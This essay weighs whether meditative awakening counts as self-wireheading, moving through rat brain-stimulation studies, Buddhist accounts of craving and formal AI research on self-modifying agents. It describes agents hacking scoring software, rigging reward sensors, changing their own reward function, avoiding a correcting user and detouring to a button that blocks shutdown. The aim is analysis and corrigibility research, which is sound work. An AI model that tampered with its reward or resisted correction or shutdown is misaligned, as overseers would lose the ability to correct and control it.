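# Whether Meditative Awakening Is a Form of Self-Wireheading

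## What wireheading and awakening mean

Meditative awakening is a lasting change that practitioners attribute to contemplative practice. Craving greatly weakens or ends, and by many accounts most suffering disappears with it. Wireheading means raising one's reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have argued over whether awakening is a form of wireheading since 2018, when a commenter applied the word to people who reported a deep calm that those close to them could not see.

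Much of the argument depends on three terms: utility function, reward signal and valence. Suppose a cook is making soup and wants the guests to eat well. The cook's utility function is a rule that assigns a value to every way the evening could go, with higher values where the guests eat well. The reward signal is brain activity that registers how well things are going when the cook tastes the soup. If the soup is better than the last batch, this activity makes the cook more likely to season it the same way again. In a computer program that learns by trial and error, the reward signal is a number. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the tasting feels. Utility, reward and valence usually rise and fall together, but they can separate. A cook with a heavy cold gets little pleasure from a soup that the guests love, and a cook who took a drug that made everything taste superb would enjoy, and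 learn to repeat, a soup that the guests couldn't finish.

### The rats at McGill

The word "wireheading" goes back to an accident at McGill University in Montreal. The psychologist James Olds meant to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain but missed and hit a nerve pathway from a different region. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account. Whenever the rat walked into one corner of a large box, the experimenter sent a mild current into its brain, and the rat kept coming back. By giving it a small shock for each step in a chosen direction, Olds could steer the rat to almost any spot. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform, with mash in both arms and the current delivered halfway down the right one. The rat learned to run to the halfway point and always stopped there without going on to the food.

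Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, taught Olds the surgical technique, and the two published the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). When Olds gave a rat a lever that delivered the current, the rat learned to use it in two to five minutes and then pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Other laboratories later measured how hard animals would work for such stimulation. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), a review, describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles, endured shocks to their feet, or pressed for 24 hours or more until they collapsed from exhaustion.

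Olds took the pressing as a sign that the current was pleasant, but according to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024), later studies favour reading it as "wanting", a drive to get the thing again, which can occur without "liking". Research on people points the same way. The drug L-DOPA produces surges of dopamine, the brain chemical most often associated with reward, yet *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reports that it does not raise people's ratings of pleasure. The paper also reports that dopamine surges correlate with how much people want more of a drug. This complicates the comparison with meditation, because a rat with strong wanting and perhaps little liking is in close to the opposite condition from a meditator who says that the wanting went away.

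### Four uses of the word

In its oldest sense, which fits the rat experiments, wireheading means stimulating pleasure directly, by any means. LessWrong's reference page *Wireheading* (2023) begins with electrical current in the brain's reward centre, then extends the term to any method that yields "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the thing we value. Its examples include heroin and gambling. Most people who use the word this way mean it as a criticism. Gómez-Emilsson does not. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), he defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time, and complains that few people have tried to make the best case for them. The Dalai Lama did not seem repelled by the idea either when he addressed the Society for Neuroscience in 2005. According to Scientific American's *Meditations on the Brain*, he remarked, only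 half joking, that if a small electrical jolt could free him of negative emotion, he would not need to meditate for hours each day. But the jolt he had in mind would remove anger and hatred, which is different from adding pleasure.

AI researchers usually mean tampering with the channel that reports reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an agent taking a shortcut through its reward sensor. A cleaning robot serves as the example in Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. The robot is supposed to earn reward by removing dirt, but if it can reach its own memory it has several easier options:

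- overwrite the stored reward with the largest number available;
- change the reward function, the rule that turns what it observes into reward, so that every state of the room scores the maximum;
- corrupt its observations, so that it sees a clean room wherever it looks;
- edit its beliefs, so that it is convinced the room is clean.

Researchers also call wireheading reward tampering, and they disagree about its borders. Majha and colleagues separate it from specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in a reward rule without changing the rule. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) classifies wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (Gao, 2022) has the narrowest definition, which covers only direct interference with the reward signal, such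 as taking drugs that mimic dopamine. It lists meditation separately, as an example of changing one's reward function. In Gao's terms, then, a meditator tampers with reward but does not wirehead.

Gao adds in a footnote that changing a reward function is not the same as changing one's ultimate goal, because what an agent has come to want can differ from the rule that trained it. Wireheading can therefore also mean that an agent rewrites its own utility function. The cook who fakes the taste of the soup still wants the guests to eat well and is deceived about whether they do, whereas a cook who rewrote the utility function would know the soup was inedible and still consider the evening a great success. If an agent makes this change because its later self will rate everything highly, it is called hedonistic self-modification here. Formal proofs about self-modifying agents deal mostly with this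 case, and their results depend on whether the agent judges the change by its present or its future utility function.

The last use comes from meditators. lsusr, who writes about meditation on LessWrong, points out that "wirehead" has two very different meanings in these debates. Usually it refers to a serious failure of heavy practice, in which the meditator numbs himself until he is almost inert. But the writer Kaj Sotala has used it for an effect of craving in ordinary people, who chase pleasant feelings and avoid unpleasant ones as if the feelings themselves were the goal. In Sotala's sense, untrained people have wirehead-like impulses, and meditation may be a remedy. Two people can therefore agree on the facts about a meditator and still disagree about whether to call him a wirehead. Below, "the meditators' use" refers to numbing.

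### Craving and the two arrows

Buddhist texts describe what practice changes in terms of dukkha, usually translated as "suffering" and sometimes as "unsatisfactoriness." Craving (taṇhā) is the grasping or resisting that turns pleasure and pain into suffering. The distinction between pain and suffering is clearest in the Sallattha Sutta (*The Arrow* in Thanissaro's translation), a discourse from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravāda Buddhism.

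In this discourse, the Buddha asks how trained and untrained people differ, since both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings. When an untrained person feels pain, he grieves and beats his breast, so he has two pains, one physical and one mental, as if an archer had shot him twice in quick succession. The trained disciple feels only the first arrow. The discourse attributes the second to how the untrained person responds to pain. He resists it and turns to sensual pleasure, the only escape he knows, and then develops a passion for that pleasure. The disciple does neither, and though he still feels pleasure and pain, he is "disjoined" from them.

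In the prose part of this text, the first arrow remains, so the signal from an injured body still arrives, and the flight into pleasure is treated as a symptom of the untrained mind. In both respects the disciple looks unlike the rat on the platform, which counts against the charge of wireheading. But the verses that close the discourse go further. They say that desirable things no longer charm the sage's mind, that he does not resist undesirable ones, and that his acceptance and rejection have ended. Read strictly, that could describe someone who no longer prefers anything to anything else, a much larger change than the loss of a second arrow. Whether an awakened person still has preferences is one of the main disputes between meditators and their critics, and this text can support either side.

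### Jhāna, cessation and awakening

At least three distinct kinds of unusual phenomena happen to meditators, and the dispute is about only one of them, a lasting change. Critics sometimes treat them all as the same thing.

A jhāna is a temporary state of deep absorption. *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional sequence of eight, in which each step removes some quality of mind. Joy and bliss mark the first two. By the fourth they have given way to equanimity, which means meeting pleasant and unpleasant experience without grasping or resisting. The remaining four have names such as "infinite space" and "nothingness". Someone who learned only the early jhānas and spent every free hour in them would resemble Olds's rat fairly closely, but a meditator who follows the full sequence leaves the bliss behind early on.

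Cessation is a temporary loss of consciousness. In the brief form, which can happen spontaneously, meditators notice a gap of milliseconds or seconds in their experience. A few advanced practitioners are said to enter the extended form, *nirodha samāpatti*, on purpose, for a period of up to seven days that they fix in advance. Reportedly, nothing can wake them, not even pain, and afterwards they have no sense that time has passed. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, marked clarity and openness follow, although the evidence for any lasting benefit is still anecdotal. From outside, a person in this state would look like the most extreme case of numbing. However, the state ends, and the classical texts restrict the extended form to people who are already at an advanced stage of awakening.

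Awakening is supposed to persist without upkeep. *Enlightenment AMA* (lsusr, 2025), a public question-and-answer thread, contrasts jhānas, which take effort to maintain, with awakening, which takes no more effort than believing in gravity. If that is right, awakening differs from the rat's lever-pressing, since the rat gave up within about seven presses once the current stopped. As an exception, lsusr mentions that the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram reported losing his insights for a time during a severe illness. lsusr estimates that awakening reduces suffering by perhaps a factor of ten, not to zero. When a reader asked what units such a figure could have, lsusr replied that frequency, duration and intensity all fall, but that it matters more that a baseline of suffering, which ordinary people have too, can go away.

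Buddhists disagree about what awakening removes. Tempone-Wiltshire (2024), in *Seeking the Neural Correlates of Awakening*, finds that all the traditions connect the Buddha's awakening with insight into how craving arises and ceases, but agree on little else. Theravāda Buddhists describe four stages, from stream-entry to the full awakening of the arahant, who has shed all of the "fetters" that bind the mind. A "non-returner", at the third stage, has lost aversion and sensual desire but still has conceit. Mahāyāna Buddhists came to equate awakening with seeing that all phenomena are empty, meaning that nothing has an independent essence. Dzogchen, a Tibetan tradition, stresses non-duality, the falling away of the division between subject and object. Buddhists within the same school also disagree over whether awakening comes suddenly or gradually, and whether it depends mainly on deep concentration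 or on insight.

The strength of the wireheading charge depends on which account of awakening is right. If awakening is essentially an insight, then a meditator's reactions change because she has learned something, and people do not ordinarily call it tampering when someone stops fearing a rope on learning that it is not a snake. The critic would have to show that the insight is false, or that the calm does not depend on it. If awakening is the removal of craving by training, with the insight as a by-product, the comparison with an agent that edits its own reward function is much closer. The comparison is closest on a view that Tempone-Wiltshire reports from some Tibetan teachings, in which awakened awareness sees all phenomena as truly beyond suffering, much like an agent for which every situation counts as good.

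### What the charge would have to find

Awakening would be wireheading in the sense of directly stimulated pleasure only if meditators had a source of pleasure they could draw on in any circumstances, and neglected other goods for it, as the hungry rat passed up the mash. Calm or the absence of distress would not be enough. The early jhānas are the natural place to look for such a source of pleasure.

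If meditation tampered with the reward channel, the meditator would lose information about how things are going. She would report ease while her body was under strain or her marriage was failing, because practice had altered the report. This description would fit an awakened person who no longer noticed a rotting tooth, but not one who felt the toothache and knew the tooth was rotting, yet did not suffer over it.

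A critic who claims that a meditator has rewritten her utility function must show that what she would choose has changed. For example, she might no longer care whether she or her children were well, having cared a great deal before. lsusr denies that losing desire has this effect and says that motivation remains, as it does in a doctor who works hard for every cancer patient but has long since stopped suffering when one dies. If the doctor's choices are the same as before, her utility function has not changed. To show hedonistic self-modification, the critic also needs evidence that the meditator made the change because her later self would be content with anything.

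If awakening were a form of numbing, pleasant and unpleasant feelings would both fade, and the person would do less, including for others. One participant in lsusr's thread compared enlightenment to athymhormic syndrome, a condition in which a stroke or injury leaves patients with hardly any drive to act. These patients may be untroubled, as awakened people say they are, so an observer can't distinguish the two conditions by a report of inner peace, but might by what the person still notices and does.

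## Formal models of agents that can change their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to change its goals so that any outcome would satisfy it. The paper proves that an agent reliably keeps its goals only if it judges the future by its present utility function, rather than its later one, and foresees that a changed version of itself would behave differently.

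In their model, the agent acts and then observes something at each time step, and the record of all actions and observations so far is the history. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, depending on the history. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay, so later scores count for less. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general.

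Every action has two parts. One affects the world, for example by moving a knight, and the other selects the utility function the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can always keep its current utility function. A new one usually brings a new policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Everitt and colleagues let the agent change itself in any way at any time, which no real machine or person could do. They exaggerate deliberately because an agent that declines to misuse unlimited power over itself would also decline to misuse limited power.

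### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have at that point. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts what its changed self would actually do. In symbols, each agent picks the action with the highest value V:

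- Hedonistic: V = E_same[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
- Ignorant: V = E_same[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]
- Realistic: V = E_changed[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the histories after one, two and three steps. The agent's present utility function is u₁, and its later ones are u₂, u₃ and so on. E is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. E_same is calculated as if the agent will follow its present policy for all later choices, while E_changed is calculated with whatever policy the agent will have by then.

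Everitt and colleagues use the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program type a command that sets its utility to 1 in all circumstances. Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.6 a step, which totals 6 with γ = 0.9. After the command, the program would have no reason to look for good moves. Suppose its careless play would then earn 0.05 a step by its original utility function, or 0.5 in total.

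| Agent | Utility function it uses | Later moves it predicts | Value of honest play | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Good ones | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Good ones | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Careless ones | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic program types the command that changes its utility function. The ignorant program rates typing it and not typing it equally, because it predicts that it will keep playing well either way. The realistic program doesn't type it.

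### What the theorems prove

In Theorem 14, Everitt and colleagues show that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to set its utility to 1 for every situation. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can total more than 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that will score everything at 1 reaches that total whatever it does in the world. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts that it will play carelessly, since its later self will score that play at 1. In the worst case, such an agent ends up caring only about its own survival, to keep enjoying its deluded rewards. It might instead not mind being switched off.

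Theorem 15 concerns ignorant agents, which assume that their present policy will make all later choices. If two plans have identical moves in the world but one also includes a self-modification, an ignorant agent therefore predicts the same future for both. It scores both futures with the same function, so the totals are equal and nothing keeps the agent from modifying itself by accident. Damage also counts as self-modification, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and breaks its own computer.

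The proof of Theorem 16, for realistic agents, goes one step at a time. Suppose an agent acts optimally by its original utility function and considers handing over to a successor that would make a worse choice after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so the worse choice lowers the successor's expected total utility. Staying as it is would give the agent a higher expected total, so it rejects the successor. Any successor it accepts must also act optimally by the original function, so the same argument applies to that successor's decisions, and so on.

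A realistic agent can still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, provided that its choices remain as good as before by the original standard. lsusr's doctor, who works as hard as ever but no longer suffers when a patient dies, would have made a harmless change. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own conduct leads to, so a successor could behave badly in situations that never arise.

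Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent still pursues it later. The theorems show that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this, since even a highly intelligent hedonistic agent would abandon its goals.

### A parent considers two practices

The same two questions apply to a person considering meditation. For example, a parent's utility might be 0.7 times their child's welfare plus 0.3 times their own calm, both measured from 0 to 1. Practice A would make the parent much calmer and leave the child as well off as before. Practice B would make the parent perfectly calm but also lead them to neglect the child.

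| | Child's welfare | Parent's calm | Utility by the old weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| After practice A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| After practice B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

A realistic parent accepts practice A and refuses practice B. The parent's new self may be content after either one, so an observer could tell which practice the parent took up only from the child's welfare.

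If practice B also changed the weights so that only calm counted, the new self would rate the result at 1.0, compared with 0.90 for practice A. A hedonistic parent would therefore choose B, knowing what would happen to the child. An ignorant parent would also choose B, but by mistake. This parent expects to keep looking after the child as attentively as before, and so predicts a welfare of 0.9 with perfect calm, for a utility of 0.93. People who neglect their families after taking up a practice may have been ignorant in this sense, with no wish to become content regardless of what happened.

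Passing the realistic test shows only that a change serves the person's present priorities. The parent's weights allow some loss to the child in exchange for perfect calm, so the old self would accept any practice that brought perfect calm and kept the child's welfare above about 0.64. Someone who cared less about the child to begin with would accept practice B.

The parent also differs from the chess program in that meditation directly changes something the parent values, their own calm. Everitt and colleagues assume that a self-modification affects an agent's utility only through the agent's later behaviour, so Theorem 16 does not cover the parent. The parent can still ask what the changed self would do and judge the result by present standards. If the parent values calm for its own sake, they have gained something from practice A. But if they value it only as a sign that the child is all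 right, practice A has changed the sign and achieved nothing else.

### Tampering with the evidence

Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for an agent that subverts the evidence or reward coming from its environment, so they don't apply it to any of these changes. They treat hedonistic self-modification as a related but separate problem. The chess program illustrates the difference. Its original utility function is the reward it receives. A realistic version would not change that function, but nothing in that function would stop it from hacking the scoring software to receive a reward of 1 at every step, which would be worth 10 by its present standard. Judging by present values therefore does not protect an agent that values only a sensor reading, and the same would be true of a person who cared only about feeling good.

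Everitt and Hutter describe this problem with a delusion function. A judge looks at the chessboard and issues an inner reward, which is 1 if the program has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. The program never sees the inner reward. It sees only an observed reward, and the delusion function d turns one into the other:

observed reward = d(inner reward)

The function d changes nothing if the sensor works properly, but returns 1 whatever the judge issued if the program has rigged the sensor. A reward-maximising agent chooses the action with the highest expected observed reward, so it rigs the sensor if it can. A utility agent scores the state of the board itself, so it gains nothing from a rigged sensor. Everitt and Hutter compare this difference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which the reward-maximising agent would enter and the utility agent would not. The machine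 offers its users the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world.

Delusion functions can differ greatly in how much information they destroy. The rigged sensor makes wins and losses look the same. A distortion that turns −1 into 0, 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 1 inflates the reward for losses and draws, but a win still beats a draw by as much as a draw beats a loss, so a program that maximised expected reward would choose the same moves as before. Everitt and Hutter would count both cases as delusion, since both alter the reward, but only the rigged sensor resembles a meditator who no longer notices a rotting tooth. If practice weakened her unpleasant feelings but kept their order intact, she could still tell which needed attention.

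Their remedy is an agent that treats reward as evidence about what is truly valuable. This agent considers only actions after which the rewards it expects to observe match the rewards that its beliefs about true value would predict. They explain the idea with a fridge. Opening a fridge can tell you whether there is milk inside, but the decision to open it should not. If you held a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you opened the door, you would be certain to see milk and would learn nothing. Similarly, if a person knows in advance that a practice will make life seem perfect whatever state her life is in, her later impression that all is well is no evidence that it is.

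The AI theorists Ring and Orseau proposed a thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control what it observes. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes the box as a precise analogue of the rat's electrode for agents that learn from reward, and reports that Ring and Orseau showed such agents will use it. Agents without a reward signal have no exact counterpart to the electrode. Hibbard gives examples of agents whose utility depends on their model of the world rather than their raw observations, and these agents do not choose to delude themselves.

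### Rocks, diamonds and intended rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) later brought both problems into one framework. It distinguishes an agent that tampers with its reward function from one that tampers with the information the function receives. In its diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Designers can therefore remove an incentive to tamper by removing the path.

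Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but they have set up the reward function wrongly, so that it rewards rocks. The function gets corrected if the agent walks past a user. The agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. What happens depends on the type of agent:

- A standard agent, which maximises whatever reward arrives, changes the function to reward both objects and then collects everything.
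- A realistic agent stays away from both the user and the tiles, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function but ignores how a change would affect its later behaviour neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It gets corrected and gathers diamonds.
- An agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about the right goal goes to the user as soon as it can, and then gathers diamonds.

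The agent that ignores the effects of a change closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016. Ignorance seemed to be a defect in that earlier agent, but here it lets a user fix a mistake, although it also leaves the agent with no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. In another version of the grid, the agent can instead tamper with its input by adding fake diamonds to what it sees.

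Everitt and colleagues define tampering as breaking the conditions under which the designers expected the reward function to match their intentions. To identify it, they must first specify those conditions and which part of the world counts as the reward function, because the agent's behaviour alone is not enough. The comparison with meditation is difficult because people have no designer, so a critic who says that awakening corrupts a person's reward signal needs to say what the signal was for. A monk's celibacy is tampering if the standard is what natural selection favoured, but it may not be if the standard is what he cared about before he took his vows.

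### Agents that could relieve their needs at will

All these results describe agents that choose perfectly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what real learning programs do when they can satisfy their needs directly. The programs had three needs that built up over time, and they received reward for relieving them by exploring, picking up a key and opening a door. They also received a reward for completing the task, which in one environment meant using the key to reach a goal behind a locked door. Some of the programs had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

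The reset should have been fairly harmless. An agent can't collect more relief than the need it started with, which in this set-up capped total relief at 0.75 per attempt. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each environment, and in every one, some way of completing the task yielded more than the cap. The best plans that used the reset did so once or twice and then completed the task. But the programs did not learn to do this. In the locked-door task, they succeeded in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 with it and 20 of 20 without it.

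In one comparison, programs that received only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while programs with needs they could reset succeeded in 1. When Metoyer penalized the programs 0.1 for each use of the reset, all of them learned the task. Without the penalty, they hardly learned a strategy, and their behaviour stayed close to random. The failure therefore did not come from what the reward favoured.

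This suggests that easy relief can harm even an agent whose values favour doing the task. A meditator could likewise value both calm and her work, yet lose the habit of working because calm was so easy to reach. The analogy is clearly limited, though, because these programs started from nothing and never learned the task, whereas most adults who take up meditation already know how to do their jobs and look after their children.

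### Does a learner want reward above all else?

The chess program that hacks its scoring software has reward as its only goal. Researchers disagree about whether a trained learner would develop this goal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that it might. Suppose we send an agent a large reward to show that we are satisfied with something in the world, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that we were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. Nothing it observes could prove this wrong, because the reward arrives every time we are satisfied. An agent that reached this conclusion would have a reason to take control of the reward.

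Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who bases his models on how the brain learns, thinks this outcome is far from inevitable. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides a learner into an agent that has desires and a "little demon" that edits them. When a reward is higher or lower than the agent's desires predicted, the demon adjusts how desirable the agent finds whatever it is thinking about at that moment. If the agent expected 10 points from a party and got −5, for example, the demon makes parties less appealing. The agent plans according to its current desires, which may be about friendship or food rather than reward.

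Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing but reward. He argues that a strong drive is unlikely to develop, partly because of timing. If credit assignment favors things that come just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself arrives slightly too late to get much credit. He calls another reason "finders keepers". A child learns early that eating candy leads to reward, and years later she learns that certain signals in her brain also predict it. By then her desire for candy already predicts the reward well, so the reward is no surprise and she doesn't learn to crave the brain signals, even though she knows about them.

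According to Byrnes, nearly everyone has a weak drive and hardly anyone has a strong one. He also cautions that feelings of pleasure and the brain's reward signal are related in complicated ways, which matters for meditation. If he is right about these drives, a typical meditator would welcome a blissful jhāna but would not give up her children for it. Her preferences could change after she tried it, however, because an intense reward would alter her desires in a way that reading about jhāna does not. Similarly, Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who wants them.

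Byrnes discusses meditation directly in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a 2025 essay. He imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is partway through a disarmament project that is going well but will take years. Somebody offers the man a meditation workshop that would make him want to relax in bliss, at peace with the world as it is. Byrnes thinks the man would certainly refuse, since losing his motivation would ruin the project. A realistic agent reasons the same way. But the refusal makes sense only if the workshop would end his motivation, and lsusr denies that awakening has this effect. If the man would work just as hard afterwards and suffer less, he has no reason to refuse. The theorems can't settle whether he would, because that is a factual question about what meditation practice does to people.

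### Where people differ from the models

A realistic agent uses a single utility function, and people don't have one. Byrnes points out that someone can want to get an early start on the day and also want to keep her head on the pillow. The demon edits desires with simple rules of thumb and does not check whether they fit together, so a plan may appeal to a person when she thinks of it one way and repel her when she thinks of it another way. The parent's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are therefore a simplification. A real parent might give calm almost no weight on a good day and more than half after a week of sleepless nights, so different practices would pass the test on different days.

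People also don't protect all their desires equally. Byrnes would not mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Many people welcome changes in their desires over the decades and consider themselves wiser for them. He admits that a cynic might say they are just rationalising changes they had no choice about.

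People also do not choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to Theorem 16 when an agent makes small errors. Errors of knowledge are fairly safe. If γ = 0.9, an agent can collect at most 10. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 a step, it loses at most 0.2, and the loss does not grow. Errors of choice are more dangerous. An agent whose choices fall short of the best by up to 0.01 can lose as much as 0.01/0.9^(t−1), measured from step t onwards. That figure grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and by step 67 the agent may have lost everything.

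Because of discounting, a large loss in the distant future counts for little now, so a slightly careless agent may accept a self-modification that causes one. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is the worst case and that an actual agent may do much better.

Practice usually changes people gradually, so small errors can add up. Suppose the parent could reach the result of practice B in five equal stages, each lowering the child's welfare by 0.1 and raising the parent's calm by 0.12. By the original weights, every stage is a loss of 0.034, and a realistic parent would refuse the first one. But suppose the parent takes it by mistake, and it shifts the weights to 0.5 and 0.5. By the new weights, each further stage is a gain of 0.01, so the parent willingly goes through the other four and reaches a result that the parent would originally have refused. A meditator who asks before each retreat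 whether she still approves of her practice may therefore miss a drift that she would have noticed if she had judged it by her original values.

### Why realistic agents refuse improvements

Using the original values also has a drawback, because they may have been wrong. The realistic agent in the grid avoided the user and kept gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

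Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes to it. The goal may still need changing, Hudson notes, because the designers specified it badly, the agent learned it wrongly, or the designers now want something different. According to Buddhist accounts of craving, ordinary people also need correction. Someone who grasps at every pleasure would, if she were a realistic agent, turn down a practice that ended the grasping, because the pleasures are what matters by her present standards. Neither her refusal beforehand nor her contentment afterward would therefore settle whether the practice corrupts people or improves them. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier or the later self's judgment should take priority.

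Hudson proposes a way to build agents that accept correction. In one example, an agent has to cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down, but it could detour to a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down, and the detour is worth 8. Hudson first allows the agent to refuse requests without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. Then, when the agent chooses, it receives the value it predicts it would get by refusing, whether or not it refuses. It also gets a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. The direct route is now worth 10 with refusal and 10.1 with acceptance, so the agent takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. Because it considers only the reward for its present choice, it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

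An agent that permits correction must also be able to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that a self-modification can raise an agent's expected utility while damaging the conditions it needs for later learning. The agent would still receive feedback, but the feedback would no longer have much effect. A meditator could run into the same problem if criticism stopped bothering her. Her choices might be as good as ever at first, and the parent's test would find nothing wrong. But if she used to change her behaviour because her husband's complaints hurt, she might now hear him out calmly and carry on as before.

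## Theories of what changes when craving ends

A meditator who hears her husband's complaints calmly can still learn from them as well as before if practice removed only her distressed reaction, but not if it removed her sense that something was wrong. In a series of essays on LessWrong in 2020, Kaj Sotala set out a theory in which practice removes only the reaction. This theory explains why he finds wirehead-like impulses in untrained people and regards meditation as a possible remedy.

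### Craving as a prediction that won't give way

Sotala starts from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and tries to reduce any mismatch. On this theory, a desire is also a prediction. Ribbonfarm's *Predictable Identities 27* (2020), which restates Sotala's model, gives the example of someone who wants pizza. She predicts the sensation of pizza in her mouth. If the sensation is missing, she can remove the mismatch by grabbing a slice or by giving up the prediction. The brain normally drops a view that the evidence contradicts, but craving can interfere with this.

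Sotala compares the result to binocular rivalry. When one eye sees a picture of Isaac Newton and the other sees a house, people see Newton for a while, then the house, then Newton again, because each interpretation fits one eye and conflicts with the other. He thinks craving produces a similar deadlock:

1. Something pleasant or unpleasant happens, or a person imagines it.
2. Craving adds a prediction that the pleasant thing will be there, or that the unpleasant thing won't.
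3. The brain searches for a plan that fits both this prediction and the facts.
4. If it finds one, the person acts on it. If not, the conflict goes on, and the stronger it is, the more she suffers.

For someone with a sore muscle, the added prediction is "I am not in pain." If she shifts her weight and the pain stops, the conflict ends. If the muscle hurts however she moves, she may imagine taking a painkiller. The imagined relief matches the prediction, but the muscle keeps hurting until she actually takes one. Two cravings can also block each other. Someone who has broken a promise to a friend wants to stop feeling guilty, so he plans to confess. Then he pictures the friend shouting at him and plans to keep quiet, which brings back the guilt.

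According to Sotala, a craving involves two hidden beliefs: that we can't be happy without what we crave, and that we can't get it without craving it. He considers both false and says craving weakens as the brain gathers evidence against them.

The comparison with vision is the weak point. A reader observed that binocular rivalry has the same structure but doesn't hurt. Sotala had already tried to address this by suggesting that the brain produces a special signal of "unsatisfactoriness" when craving resists experience, but he agreed that the objection weakened his explanation and said he had a better one that he hadn't yet written up. He offers the mechanism as an analogy, and his account of what people crave doesn't depend on it.

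### When the feeling becomes the goal

On that account, the target of craving is always a feeling, even when it seems to be something in the world. In Sotala's main example, a woman with a bad tooth knows that an operation at the dentist would save her a lot of pain later. But the thought of the drill is unpleasant, so if she craves comfort, she starts thinking about something else. She feels better for a moment, and the tooth gets worse. In the same way, someone whose best plan gives a 10% chance of survival may refuse to consider it because the thought of dying is unbearable, and so lose that chance.

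Sotala calls such impulses "wireheading-like" because the person protects a feeling while neglecting what it normally indicates. The comparison is loose, since the woman doesn't raise her reward signal directly, as Olds's rat did. She is more like the cleaning robot that points its camera away from the dirt. But the resemblance is close enough to suggest the reverse of the critics' charge, that craving is more like wireheading than awakening is.

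Motivations other than craving can aim at anything, including pleasure. Sotala allows that wanting to save the world can be a craving and that wanting a pleasant evening need not be. The difference appears when there is an obstacle. A person who wants comfort without craving it can think about the dentist's drill, give the unpleasantness its due weight and book the appointment, because going now means less discomfort overall.

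He also sees some value in craving. If the 10% estimate was wrong, the person who refuses to accept it may be the one who finds a better plan.

### Why treat a rotting tooth?

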